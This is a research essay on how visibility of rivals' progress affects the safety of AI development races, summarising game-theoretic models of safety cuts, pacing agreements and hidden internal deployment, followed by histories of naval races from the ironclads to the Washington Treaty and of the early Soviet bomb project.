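| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

To see why full knowledge is dangerous, suppose that enmity is 1 and the leader is 0.3 ahead. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower could win by choosing slightly less than 0.2. Its AI would then have nearly a 20 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, which is better for the follower than losing. The leader knows this, so it cuts its own safety to 0.3. The follower could now draw level only by taking no precautions, so it gives up, but the leader's AI has a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If the gap were 1 or more, the leader could take every precaution and still win.

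This race therefore becomes more dangerous as the visible gap between teams narrows. When teams know only their own capability, only the weak ones take risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When teams can also see each other's capability, two strong teams will take risks if they are close. Seeing rivals can instead make the race safer when enmity is low and capability matters little, as in the last row of the table. In that case, most teams are weak enough to take large risks if they can't see their rivals, and some would take smaller risks if they could.

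A narrow gap is dangerous because of how much the teams mind losing, so a bargain that makes losing less bad makes them safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a bargain to the same model. Every firm promises to give away a share of any enormous profits from AI. If firms pledge half, and consider the donations 40 per cent as bad as a disaster, their effective enmity falls by three-eighths. The leader in the example would then raise its safety from 0.3 to 0.48.

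Bova and his colleagues also find that firms often have more reason to join once they know everyone's capabilities, and that firms that joined earlier would rarely want to leave. So knowing rivals' capabilities can make it easier to agree on a way out of a race, even though it makes an unregulated race more dangerous. This assumes the winner keeps its promise, and Bova and his colleagues concede that a firm with such profits might become powerful enough to obstruct the courts. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager study a bargain in which the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. This bargain doesn't depend on the winner's generosity after the race, and under some conditions each side keeps it out of self-interest.

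### When the better team can lose

In the model used by Armstrong and his co-authors, the team with the highest score always wins. Real research involves luck, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, show that this changes the answer. They give the first of two states the following chance of winning:

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

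Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718…, not enmity. The terms k₁ and k₂ are the two states' capabilities minus their safety, and m is called decisiveness. A state that is ahead by 0.2 has a 55 per cent chance of winning if m is 1 and a 98 per cent chance if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the race becomes the one in *Racing to the Precipice*.

When states learn each other's capabilities, those that turn out to be far apart compete less, while those that turn out to be close drop their precautions. Emery-Xu and his co-authors find that the second effect is larger only when decisiveness is high, meaning that the outcome depends little on luck. Otherwise, public knowledge of capabilities makes the race safer than if each state knew only its own. When the race depends largely on luck, dropping a precaution only slightly improves a state's chance of winning, so even close rivals have less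 reason to do it.

Decisiveness is likely to be high when the new technology is a version of an existing one and states know how to turn resources into progress, and low when they must search widely for a method that works. The search for the first atomic bomb was uncertain in this way, and the Americans did not know how far the Germans had got. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail, so in his case at least, a clear view of the rival would have encouraged restraint.

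Whether a distant follower gives up also depends on how hostile it is. *Racing to the Precipice* leaves out teams that would rather see a disaster than a rival's victory. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022) finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower uses a risky technology only if it catches up. But according to Emery-Xu and his colleagues, an earlier version of that work found that a larger gap makes a race between very hostile rivals more dangerous. A follower determined not to lose may use a technology before anyone knows how to make it safe, because it would be sure to lose if it were cautious.

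In the basic version of Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, but they also consider a version in which the loser's carelessness can cause one. The more the loser's carelessness matters relative to the winner's, the more dangerous the race becomes. Each state has to provide its own precautions, but everyone benefits from them, so each state takes too few.

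### Watching a rival stop

In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues, competitors choose their precautions only once, so if one turns out to be more careful than expected, the others cannot respond. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms watch each other throughout. Each advances at the same speed until it decides to stop, and stopping is permanent. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is advancing, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits, so unlike in the patent races described earlier, the firm in front endangers both. Once both have stopped, the danger ends and they keep earning money from what they have built.

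Suppose each firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.5 a year, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 0.25. The hazard, meaning the yearly rate at which disaster strikes, starts at 0.1 (roughly a 10 per cent chance in the first year) and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.2 a year. It reaches 0.5 after about eight years. From then on, a firm whose rival has stopped would also want to stop, because the danger of continuing outweighs the extra profit.

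This makes eight years a limit for both firms if each immediately sees what the other does. If both are still racing when they reach it, either can stop and be sure that the other will see this and stop too. Stopping together is then better than continuing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that no equilibrium goes beyond this limit. (An equilibrium is a set of plans that no firm would want to change if the other kept to its own.)

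Prompt observation prevents the worst outcome, but the limit is still later than the firms would like. If both advance, each gains only 0.25 a year, because its rival's progress cancels half the benefit of its own. The hazard passes 0.25 after about four and a half years, so under a binding contract both firms would stop then. Without a contract, a firm that stopped then would leave its rival to continue alone until year eight.

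If news of a stop takes time to arrive, a firm that stops first falls behind while its unaware rival keeps racing, so the danger continues. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the hazard is constant at 1 a year, which means a 63 per cent chance of disaster in each year of racing. Gains and losses are as before, and firms discount future profits at 10 per cent a year. Both firms would be better off stopping at once. But if news takes more than 15 years on average to arrive, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. There are also equilibria in which both stop.

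The limit is as long as fifteen years because racing is so dangerous in this example. If the hazard is 0.55 instead of 1, their formula gives a limit of six years. News must arrive faster when the technology is less dangerous, because a firm loses less by continuing to race. When news arrives faster than the limit, both firms stop in every equilibrium. Each would rather stop second, but the second firm gains only the extra profit it earns before it hears the news, so it isn't worth holding out for long.

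### When more transparency hurts

So far each firm has been sure that its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm may face a rival that will never stop, whatever happens. With the same numbers and a hazard of 1, let each firm believe that there is only about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational. Such slight trust can matter here only because racing is so deadly. What two rational firms do now depends on how long news of a stop takes to arrive:

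| Average delay | Result |
|---|---|
| More than about 28 months | Both may stop at once, or neither may ever stop |
| About 7 to 28 months | Neither ever stops |
| Less than about 7 months | A firm can gain by stopping first, and a rational rival follows |

If news is slow, a firm loses a lot by racing on until its rival has proved that it is rational, so both firms may stop on a date that each expects the other to choose. With faster news, a firm loses less by waiting for proof, so each plans to race on and to stop only after it sees the other stop. If both do this, neither stops. Once news is very fast, a firm can risk stopping first, because it won't be the only one stopped for long. Even with instant news, at this level of trust, the probability that two rational firms never stop can be as high as 30 per cent.

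In this example, inspectors who cut the delay from three years to one would destroy the only possible agreement, and they would have to cut it to about six months to make another one possible. With more trust, the firms can avoid this problem. It complicates negotiators' efforts to build up inspections gradually, because a modest improvement may give each side a reason to let the other go first. But this result assumes that stopping is permanent. Fudenberg and Koh point out that if firms could resume, the threat to do so might keep a race going beyond the eight-year limit or persuade both to stop well before it.

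### Slowing down and starting again

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, allow firms to pause and resume. They wrote this model in September 2026, when the heads of several AI companies were calling for pacing. It uses the following quantities:

- **A** is a firm's capability. It grows at a speed that the firm chooses, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing).
- **X** is the safety threshold, the highest capability that is safe given the state of safety research. It rises at a fixed speed, **g**, which is more than 0 and less than 1.
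- **D** is the distance between the more capable firm and the threshold. There is no danger while D is zero or negative. Above the threshold there is a hazard, which stays the same or rises as D increases.
- **α** is the rate at which a firm's own capability raises its profit, and **β** is the rate at which its rival's capability lowers it. α is larger than β.

A firm with capability A₁ whose rival has capability A₂ earns e^(αA₁ − βA₂) until a disaster occurs. A firm that is pacing advances at speed g, the same speed as the threshold. A firm above the threshold remains dangerous even while it pauses, whereas in *Racing to Ruin* the danger ended when both firms stopped.

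To compare different patterns of risk, Fudenberg and Koh convert each into a single number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make racing forever from the threshold as valuable as it is under the actual hazard. They compare the effective hazard with two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.

If the own gain (α) is 2, the rival loss (β) is 1 and the safety speed (g) is 1/2, a firm that races advances half a unit more each year than one that paces. When both race, each firm's profit grows faster by ½ × (2 − 1) = 0.5 a year than if both pace, because each gains from its own extra progress and loses from its rival's. If the effective hazard is below 0.5, both firms prefer this extra growth despite the danger.

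Now suppose that the rival will race whatever happens. A firm that slows down alone gives up ½ × 2 = 1 a year in profit growth, and its rival gives up nothing in return. Slowing down is worth this only if the effective hazard is above 1. The cutoffs are therefore 0.5 and 1:

| Effective hazard | Racing by both firms | Pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | An equilibrium | Level firms at the threshold cannot keep it up |
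| From 0.5 to 1 | An equilibrium | Also an equilibrium |
| Above 1 | Not an equilibrium | An equilibrium |

These results are for firms whose plans depend only on current capabilities and the threshold, not on how they got there.

In the middle range, a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9. Two level firms can expect a discounted total of 0.40 per unit of current profit if they pace together, and 0.345 if they race. But a firm cannot reach the better result by itself. A leader that slows down until an always-racing follower has caught up, and then races again, gets 0.340, slightly less than if it had raced from the start.

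The usual argument for racing assumes a harsher situation. *Against racing to AGI*, which criticises that argument, represents the situation as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which racing is best whatever the rival does. Firms in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model are closer to a Stag Hunt, because each can see and answer the rival's move, so a firm that sprints cannot easily stay alone in front.

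### Matching during restraint

In the pacing equilibrium, the follower races at full speed until it catches up, while the leader may slow down and let it, so matching and restraint can happen at the same time. For example, if the leader is at the threshold and 0.1 ahead, it advances at a speed of 1/2 and the follower at a speed of 1, so the follower draws level in a fifth of a year, or about ten weeks. Once the follower has caught up, both firms pace.

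A follower that held back early would weaken the arrangement, because the leader would have to wait longer for it and would be less willing to slow down. So if the historical record shows a follower speeding up after seeing a leader's success, an observer can't conclude that restraint has failed. The useful evidence is whether the leader slows down and what both do once they are level.

The leader doesn't always slow down. If it begins above the threshold, it may pause at once, or race a little further and then pause. If safety is too far behind, waiting for it to catch up would be so long and dangerous that the leader races forever. A pacing agreement that would have worked early in a race may therefore fail later, even though the firms and their profits haven't changed.

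Faster safety research makes pacing easier, because it reduces what a firm gives up by staying at the threshold. If g rises from 1/2 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4. With a constant hazard of 0.45, firms that would always have raced at the lower speed can now pace, and it is no longer an equilibrium for both to race. Patience also helps if the hazard rises during a race, because patient firms care more about later, greater dangers.

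The model assumes that both firms know the hazard and agree on it, but real developers disagree about how dangerous AI is. A leader that put the effective hazard at 0.3 would see no reason to pace, even if the follower put it at 1.2 and could watch everything the leader did. The model also assumes that safety research advances at the same rate whether firms race or pause. *Against racing to AGI* reports that supporters of racing argue that researchers learn to control advanced AI largely by studying it. If they are right, a pause would also slow safety research and improve safety less than the model implies.

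### Models that rivals cannot see

AI companies use models internally before they release them, which Fudenberg and Koh represent by a fixed deployment lag, L. A new model earns money, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only when the firm deploys it. A firm that promised to pace could therefore race in secret for a period of L and build up a lead of (1 − g)L. It would keep that lead even if the rival then raced at full speed, because both have the same top speed.

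Longer lags make secret racing more profitable. In the middle range of hazards, provided the hazard never reaches the upper cutoff, pacing can survive only if the lag is no longer than a certain maximum. With the same numbers as before, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9, the maximum is about seven months. With a hazard of 0.7, it is a little over two months. The discount rate is very high because profits in this example grow so quickly, so these times are illustrations, not estimates for real companies. Pacing fails at any lag if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and can survive any lag if the hazard is above the upper cutoff.

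A public release gives rivals little warning if the model has already been running internally for a year. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests advanced AI models. This would shorten the time a firm could race unseen, so it would gain less by cheating. In *Racing to Ruin*, somewhat faster news destroyed an agreement, but this doesn't happen in Fudenberg and Koh's model because the firms can resume and neither doubts that the other is rational. In practice, firms are likely to have both doubts about a rival and the freedom to resume, and neither paper combines them.

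The models are compatible. Knowing a rival's ability increases danger when the competitors are close, the better one nearly always wins, and neither can respond once it has chosen. Knowing a rival's behaviour helps when competitors can respond, the danger is great enough, and news arrives quickly. A published test score shows a firm how able its rival is but gives little indication of whether the rival has since slowed down. An evaluator inside the rival company could find that out.

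### The cost of being seen

These models include no downside to observation, but a state that lets its rival look inside its programmes may give away military secrets. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this is the main obstacle to limits on arms. Inspectors must see enough to know that a state is complying, but if they see too much, the rival learns where the weapons are or how weak the state is, and can use this to attack. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the United States and the Soviet Union.

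Suppose that a state has 100 military sites and will cheat on an arms limit unless inspectors can visit at least 70 of them. If its rival knew the layout of more than 50, it could destroy the state's forces in a surprise attack. Enough visits to verify the limit would therefore leave the state open to attack, and the two sides might fail to agree on the limit even if both prefer it to an arms race. If the state makes its forces harder to destroy, so that it can safely open 80 sites, an agreement becomes possible. Inspection methods that reveal only whether a state is complying would have a similar effect.

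An evaluator who can examine an AI company's models might leak the methods, or even the weights, to a rival. Reporting only how capable the models are would give away much less, but it could still encourage the rival to try harder by showing that those capabilities are achievable. The company may also fear that the report will show how close the rival is, which is the situation that *Racing to the Precipice* found most dangerous.

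States also decide what to show. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2019) examines this choice in long peacetime military competitions. A state that reveals a secret capability may gain political influence, since a weapon cannot deter a rival that doesn't know about it. But the rival can then prepare for the weapon, which makes it less useful in a war. Green and Long find that states are more likely to reveal a capability when it could be duplicated and when they doubt that the rival can counter it. A state has less to lose by revealing a capability that could be duplicated, because a duplicate could replace whatever the rival learned to defeat.

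The visible gaps in the historical record are therefore not a fair sample of all gaps. Suppose that leaders have 100 secret capabilities, half easy to counter and half hard. Followers counter 80 per cent of the easy ones they learn about and 20 per cent of the hard ones. If leaders revealed everything, followers would counter half. If leaders instead reveal 40 of the hard ones and only 10 of the easy ones, followers counter 16 out of 50, or 32 per cent. A historian who looked only at these cases would underestimate how readily followers counter capabilities in general.

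Espionage uncovers some hidden leads, but a follower that has stolen a secret usually keeps quiet about it, so its response may look like an independent programme until the archives open. Leaders also claim capabilities they don't have, as Khrushchev did with Soviet missiles.

David Allison and Stephen Herzog replied to Green and Long that revealing a capability also risks spreading it, because a rival or a third state may learn enough to build the same thing. If leaders take this risk into account, they will hide the capabilities that are easiest to copy as well as those that are easiest to counter, so the visible cases will also understate how readily followers match a lead. If leaders overlook the risk, they will sometimes reveal a capability because the rival can't counter it, and the rival will then build its own.

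## Warships: from the first ironclads to the Washington Treaty

France made no effort to hide the warship that threatened to make the British fleet obsolete. In 1858 Lieutenant Colonel Claremont, the British military attaché in Paris, visited the dockyard at Toulon and saw a large steam frigate under construction. He also watched gunners fire at iron plates from twenty metres. Hollow and solid shot shattered, and even cast-steel shot split the plates without going through. The frigate became *Gloire*, which Breemer (2011), in *The Great Race*, calls the first large warship to combine armour, steam power and guns that fired explosive shells.

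The French emperor, Napoleon III, wanted Britain to see his new warships. He hoped to redraw Europe's borders with British support, and he thought Britain would be more cooperative if his fleet could attack its dockyards. The British government obtained detailed drawings of the ships, according to Lambert (1998), *Politics, Technology and Policy-Making, 1859-1865*.

### A follower that could afford to wait

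France ordered its first three ironclads, including *Gloire*, in March 1858. Britain and France had both built armoured floating batteries during the Crimean War, and British designers had already drawn up an ironclad by the time of the French order. The Admiralty, which ran the British navy, did not want to start a new arms race, but *Gloire* gave it a reason to build an ironclad.

Britain let France go first with ironclads because it had a far larger shipbuilding industry and expected to outbuild France if it had to. In *Arms Races* (1958), the political scientist Samuel Huntington describes this as an old British rule. The navy would never introduce anything that made its own ships obsolete, but it would rush to restore its lead if another country did.

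In May 1859 the Admiralty ordered *Warrior*, which had an iron hull where *Gloire* had a wooden one. *Warrior* was also much larger, at about 9,100 tons to *Gloire*'s 5,500, and slightly faster. France completed *Gloire* in August 1860. Britain launched *Warrior* that December and completed it in October 1861. The response lag was about three years from Claremont's report, but France had a finished ironclad for only the last fourteen months of that time.

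France then ordered ten more ironclads, and the British naval attaché confirmed the order in February 1861. The admirals on the Admiralty Board warned that France might command the Channel by the spring of 1862, and they wanted ten new iron ships and ten conversions of old sailing ships. The Duke of Somerset, the minister in charge of the navy, held off because he knew that French work had slowed and wanted to see how *Warrior* performed before he ordered many more like it. That summer he decided to convert five half-built wooden battleships. The first of them, *Royal Oak*, was ready in 1863, two years before the first of the ten new French ships.

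Huntington considers this a narrow escape for Britain. The Admiralty kept laying down wooden battleships until 1860, four years after France had stopped, and in 1861 it made its largest ever request for timber. From 1860 to 1865 France was equal to Britain or ahead of it in ironclads. In February 1863 each navy had four ready for action, with 146 guns on the French ships and 116 on the British. Lambert thinks the danger was much smaller. He argues that the prime minister, Lord Palmerston, never thought the ironclads a serious threat and used the public alarm to raise money for defence. The wooden hulls looked wasteful, but they made the quick conversions possible.

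France may well have been ahead for a few years without being able to do much with its lead. Waiting was also safer for Britain because Napoleon wanted British support more than war. Somerset's patience would have been riskier if France's ruler had been set on attacking in 1861.

Some British politicians, including William Gladstone, the finance minister, and Richard Cobden, a campaigner for free trade and low military spending, wanted to negotiate limits with France instead. Palmerston replied that a treaty would "shackle the free action and discretion of England". The two sides could not agree on what France was spending. French ministers told British visitors that the published figures were exaggerated, and Lambert suspects them of spreading disinformation. The number of ships was easier to check, because the attaché could count them in the yards.

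The race became too expensive for France. In December 1861 Napoleon gave up his power to raise extra funds without consulting the legislature, and work on the ships already ordered dragged on until 1867. British gunmakers also learned to pierce armour. French plate was weaker than British, and by the end of 1863 it was clear that French guns could do little against British ships. By 1866 Britain had nineteen ironclads and France thirteen.

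### Why Britain made its own fleet obsolete

In 1904 Admiral Sir John Fisher proposed that Britain abandon its old rule of waiting for rivals and be the first to build a battleship armed almost entirely with heavy guns. It would outclass every battleship afloat, including Britain's own. Fisher thought that other navies would build such a ship anyway. Several had been considering one since 1903, the Russo-Japanese War strengthened the case for heavy guns, and the United States authorised two similar ships in March 1905. Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought* in February 1906 and had it in service by December.

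Britain lost a large part of its existing lead by introducing the *Dreadnought*. In 1908 it had 63 of the older battleships to Germany's 26, a ratio of about 2.4 to 1, but had authorised only 12 of the new type to Germany's nine, or about 1.3 to 1. Other navies could build such ships, and the political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli use the *Dreadnought* as an example of easy imitation.

Huntington believes Fisher was right, since Germany never had more than 64 per cent of Britain's strength in the new ships. Waiting might also have worked, as it had against France. But Germany was a stronger industrial rival than France had been, and a country that waits has to be sure it can catch up. Fisher's shipyard also finished the *Dreadnought* little more than a year after laying it down, so rivals had much less warning than Britain had of *Gloire*.

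### Did the *Dreadnought* start the German challenge?

Laws of 1898 and 1900 had committed Germany to a large battle fleet before Britain built *Dreadnought*. The fleet's architect, Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, aimed for two big ships for every three British ones. He reasoned that Britain would not risk a battle that left it too weak to face France and Russia, and would therefore have to treat Germany as an equal. According to Dirk Bönker's *The Making of a Naval Race*, an article in the First World War encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, Germany fitted the new type of ship into this programme. A law of 1906 provided for three large ships a year, and another of 1908 raised the rate to four a year for four years. *Nassau*, the first German dreadnought, entered service in October 1909, nearly three years after *Dreadnought*.

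The *Dreadnought* therefore redirected a German challenge that had begun eight years earlier, and may also have enlarged it. Huntington argues that the fresh start let German leaders hope for equality with Britain, whereas before they had wanted only a fleet dangerous enough to make Britain cautious. Germany's higher building rate of 1908 fits this argument, but the date alone doesn't prove that Germany would have kept to the lower rate without the *Dreadnought*.

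Tirpitz expected a race in numbers. He calculated that a German fleet of 60 battleships would oblige Britain to have at least 90, which he thought it could neither pay for nor crew. Seligmann (2016) explains in *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage?* that Britain built more ships in response and also kept making them bigger, faster and better armed, so each new ship cost both sides more.

In 1909 the British government suspected that Germany was secretly building warships faster than it had announced, so it authorised four additional "contingency" dreadnoughts. The suspicion turned out to be groundless. Like the Americans who later miscounted Soviet missiles, the British were reacting to a forecast of what a rival would build, but Germany still had to take the extra ships into account.

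| Date | Ships counted | Innovator | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1861 | Ironclads built or building | France 15 | Britain 7 |
| 1866 | Ironclads in the fleet | France 13 | Britain 19 |
| 1908 | Dreadnoughts authorised | Britain 12 | Germany 9 |
| 1914 | Dreadnoughts and battle cruisers built or building | Britain 45 | Germany 26 |

(A battle cruiser carried guns as heavy as a battleship's but had thinner armour and was faster.)

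Britain could also have tried to destroy the German fleet before it grew, as it had attacked Copenhagen in 1807 to put the Danish navy out of action. Tirpitz expected a "danger zone" in which his fleet would be large enough to provoke such an attack but too small to survive it, and Germans repeatedly feared that the British were about to attack. Some senior people in Britain discussed the idea, but the government never seriously considered it. Huntington thinks preventive war can be a rational choice for a state that has no allies and doubts that it can keep up, but Britain had reached understandings with France and Russia and was winning the race.

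### Talks and a building holiday

In February 1912 the British war minister, Richard Haldane, spent two days in Berlin looking for a way to end the race. The Germans wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a future European war, and the British wanted large cuts in German shipbuilding. Neither side would accept the other's demand. Several German chancellors had wanted a naval agreement, but Tirpitz could block any he disliked. Bönker concludes that the talks never had a chance.

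Between 1912 and 1914, Winston Churchill, then the minister in charge of the navy, repeatedly proposed a building "holiday". In 1913 he offered to delay four big British ships for a year if Germany would delay two. This would have preserved Britain's lead and saved it the cost of defending that lead. Huntington observes that the leading side often proposes a freeze, while the side behind asks for equality or for deep cuts by everyone. The Germans saw such offers as an attempt to stop the race when Britain's advantage was greatest. Bönker calls the later talk of holidays propaganda.

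The race slackened anyway. Germany had neglected its army while it built ships, and in 1911 its leaders realised that they were falling behind France and Russia on land. They shifted their effort to the army, and Tirpitz informally accepted a ratio of 16 British capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) to 10 German ones. Germany and Britain went to war in 1914. Bönker does not think the naval race caused the decision to fight, but it had soured relations between the two countries, and losing it added to German leaders' fear of decline.

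### Action and reaction, or pressure from within?

Historians disagree about how far the British and German navies were responding to each other. Revisionists, including Jon Sumida, argue that the German fleet hardly worried British naval leaders, who were more concerned about France and Russia, whose fast armoured cruisers could attack British trade around the world. In their account, Fisher wanted to meet that threat with battle cruisers and defend the British coast with torpedo craft. The Admiralty, they argue, used public fear of Germany to get money from a reluctant Treasury.

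Seligmann rejects this. Japan had destroyed most of the Russian fleet by 1905, and British naval intelligence had been writing about the German danger since the start of the century. The navy also kept ordering battleships, which suggests it still believed in them, and it stationed the new ones in the North Sea, facing Germany. *Righting the Scholarship* (2015), a review of four historians' work on the battle cruiser, shows how hard it is to separate strategy from money. It connects the ship both with naval finance around 1908 and with a change in the rule that Britain's fleet should match the next two largest fleets combined.

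Bönker's chronology reconciles some of these claims. He agrees with the revisionists that Germany was not Britain's main concern until well after 1906, and with Seligmann that it did become the main concern. By 1908 Britain was planning new warships with the German fleet in mind, although it still had an empire to defend against other powers.

German policy looks less like a reaction. Parliament had fixed the building schedule by law years ahead, and shipbuilders, newspapers, political parties and a large navy league all supported it. After Britain decided to build extra ships in 1909, Germany kept to the four ships a year it had chosen in 1908. In Richardson's equations, each side's building rises with its rival's arms, so by that logic Germany should have built faster. It may have wanted to but lacked the money. Still, the evidence fits the view that Germany began the race for its own reasons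 and Britain did most of the reacting.

### Races in quantity and in quality

Huntington divides arms races into two kinds. In a quantitative race, each side expands the forces it already has, as France and Germany did before 1914 by adding soldiers. In a qualitative race, each side replaces its weapons with better ones. He compares a quantitative race to a marathon that ends only when one runner is exhausted or pulls out a gun. He likens a qualitative race to a series of sprints, each from a new starting line, so a side that loses one can still win the next.

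He expects races in quality to keep rivals roughly equal and to be less likely to end in war than races in numbers. A new weapon makes the leader's stock of old ones less valuable. Scientists in different countries tend to reach the same answer at about the same time, and a new weapon takes so long to produce in numbers that the rival can start its own before the leader benefits. A race in numbers demands ever more money and men, and governments stir up hatred of the enemy to get them. Eventually war may seem better than continuing the race.

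New warship designs helped the weaker navy for a while, but each one started a new race to build more ships, so the richer country was ahead again within a few years. Several countries were also moving towards the all-big-gun ship at the same time. Huntington says that if Germany had introduced a still better battleship in 1909, Britain would have had to start again. But Britain made most of the later improvements itself and used them to make the race more expensive.

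His evidence that better weapons do not raise military budgets is also selective. He cites the fall in British naval spending from £35.5 million in 1903–04 to £32.2 million in 1908–09, after the *Dreadnought* appeared. But his figures stop just before the scare of 1909, when the government ordered its extra ships and raised taxes to pay for the fleet.

The army race that followed the naval one does fit Huntington's theory, since it was a race in numbers and ended in war after three years. But a race in numbers may be more a sign of coming war than a cause of it. The editors who reprinted his essay in 1987 suggested that governments that expect to fight soon want more of the weapons they already have, while those that expect years of peace have time for long research.

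### The Washington Treaty

In 1916 the United States adopted a plan to build ten battleships and six battle cruisers, enough to give it the strongest fleet in the world. Britain still had more ships in 1921, but it was deep in debt from the war. Japan had its own plan for eight new battleships and eight battle cruisers, and its navy was already taking about a third of the national budget. Neither country could afford to match the Americans for long. But the American lead was mostly in unfinished ships, and Congress was reluctant to pay for them.

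The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington in November 1921 by offering to scrap thirty capital ships, half of them unfinished, if Britain and Japan also made cuts. The treaty that five countries signed the following February set the total tonnage of capital ships in these proportions:

| United States | Britain | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
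| 5 | 5 | 3 | 1.75 | 1.75 |

With a few exceptions, the five powers also agreed to build no new capital ships for ten years. Later ships could displace no more than 35,000 tons and carry guns no larger than 16 inches. Japan had wanted seven-tenths of the American tonnage, but American codebreakers had read the instructions to its delegates and knew that it would settle for six-tenths. Japan accepted that ratio once the United States and Britain had promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific.

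The treaty provided for no inspectors, but battleships were hard to build in secret. Each took years to build in one of a few large yards, legislatures voted the money in public, and attachés could watch the hull grow. Huntington considers it important that the rivals also wanted the same kind of ship. Counting is usually enough to compare two similar forces, while comparing bombers with air defences requires judging how well each would work. Weight was harder to check than numbers, and both Japan and Italy later built cruisers heavier than the treaty allowed.

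Cruisers were smaller and faster than battleships, and useful for patrolling and protecting trade. The treaty limited each to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but set no limit on how many a country could have, so navies began to build them up to the maximum size. Britain and the United States tried to agree on a limit to their numbers at Geneva in 1927 and failed. Britain had long measured its battleships against those of its rivals, but it said that the size of its empire determined how many cruisers it needed. A ratio could not satisfy Britain because it claimed to need a fixed number of cruisers, however many other countries had.

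The London Treaty of 1930 finally limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines and ended the Anglo-American competition. It also gave Japan more than six-tenths in several types of ship, including equality in submarines. This did not satisfy Japan's "Fleet Faction", which had opposed the ratios from the start and was gaining influence over the "Treaty Faction" that had negotiated them. Japan gave notice of withdrawal in December 1934, and the limits expired two years later.

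Huntington points out that Japan had lived with the inferior ratio for over a decade, until control of the country changed. Patell and Guest worry that a restrained leader may be succeeded by an aggressive one, and this can happen on the weaker side too. The United States began to build again, and Huntington sees the Japanese attack in 1941 as partly an attempt to act before the new American ships ended Japan's superiority in the western Pacific.

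Churchill's proposed naval holiday failed and Hughes's succeeded largely because of timing. By 1912 the ships that gave Britain its lead were already in service, so a freeze offered Germany little except savings. In 1921 the Americans had started most of their new ships but not finished them. A freeze could save them money, keep Britain in equal first place, and stop Japan from falling below six-tenths of the strength of either navy.

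Britain prevailed in its naval races with both France and Germany because it was richer and Parliament was willing to spend the money on ships. Germany was far from poor. In 1899 a German delegate told a disarmament conference that taxes were not crushing the German people, yet a decade later the government struggled to find new revenue for the navy. The United States was richer still in 1921, but it preferred a treaty. Being able to count ships helped that treaty last, although in 1909 the British had misjudged how many ships Germany was about to build.

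## Nuclear, missile, biological and space weapons since 1945

Secrecy makes it hard to tell when a lead in these weapons became visible and when the rival began work. A naval attaché could judge a rival's progress by walking round a dockyard, but Soviet leaders learned that an atomic bomb was feasible from a stolen British report, nearly four years before anyone exploded one. Enough archives have opened since the Cold War, however, to date most of the famous cases.

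### The Soviet bomb project before Hiroshima

The Soviet nuclear project was almost three years old when the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. In September 1942 the Soviet State Defense Committee (1942) issued Decree No. 2352, ordering the Academy of Sciences to resume its uranium research and report by the following April on whether a bomb was possible. Mateusz, in an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, nonetheless repeats the common view that the Soviet Union developed nuclear weapons because of the Manhattan Project, which built the American bomb, and the bombing of the two cities.

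The work the Soviet Union resumed had begun in 1939, soon after the discovery of nuclear fission. By 1941 the physicists Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton had calculated that a bomb would need only about ten kilograms of uranium. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, notes in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that they started from the same published paper as the scientists who persuaded Britain to try to build a bomb.

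Foreign research probably influenced the Soviet decision in 1942 to resume nuclear work. The British report, which reached Moscow in October 1941, said that a bomb was feasible within a few years. Nobody acted on it, because the German army was approaching the city and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. The order to resume work came a year later, after Stalin received information about German research. Hiroshima cannot have started the Soviet project, because it was already under way by then.

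During the war the Soviet bomb project was small. The Nuclear Museum counts about twenty physicists, and Holloway estimates that no more than 1,000 people in total were working on it in early 1945. That May, Beria and Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge, asked for another 400 staff for Kurchatov's laboratory. Two weeks after Hiroshima, an edict of the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) put Beria at the head of a special committee with power over everything from uranium mines to bomb production. By 1951 the project employed more than 600,000 people, about half of them to find and mine uranium. The May request roughly reflects Soviet plans before Hiroshima, so the bombing must account for much of the difference.

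The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. The speed astonished Americans, but Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb by 1947. Some Americans had made good forecasts. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who managed wartime science for the government, warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. In 1946 the CIA guessed that the Soviets would have a bomb between 1950 and 1953.

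### What the spies saved

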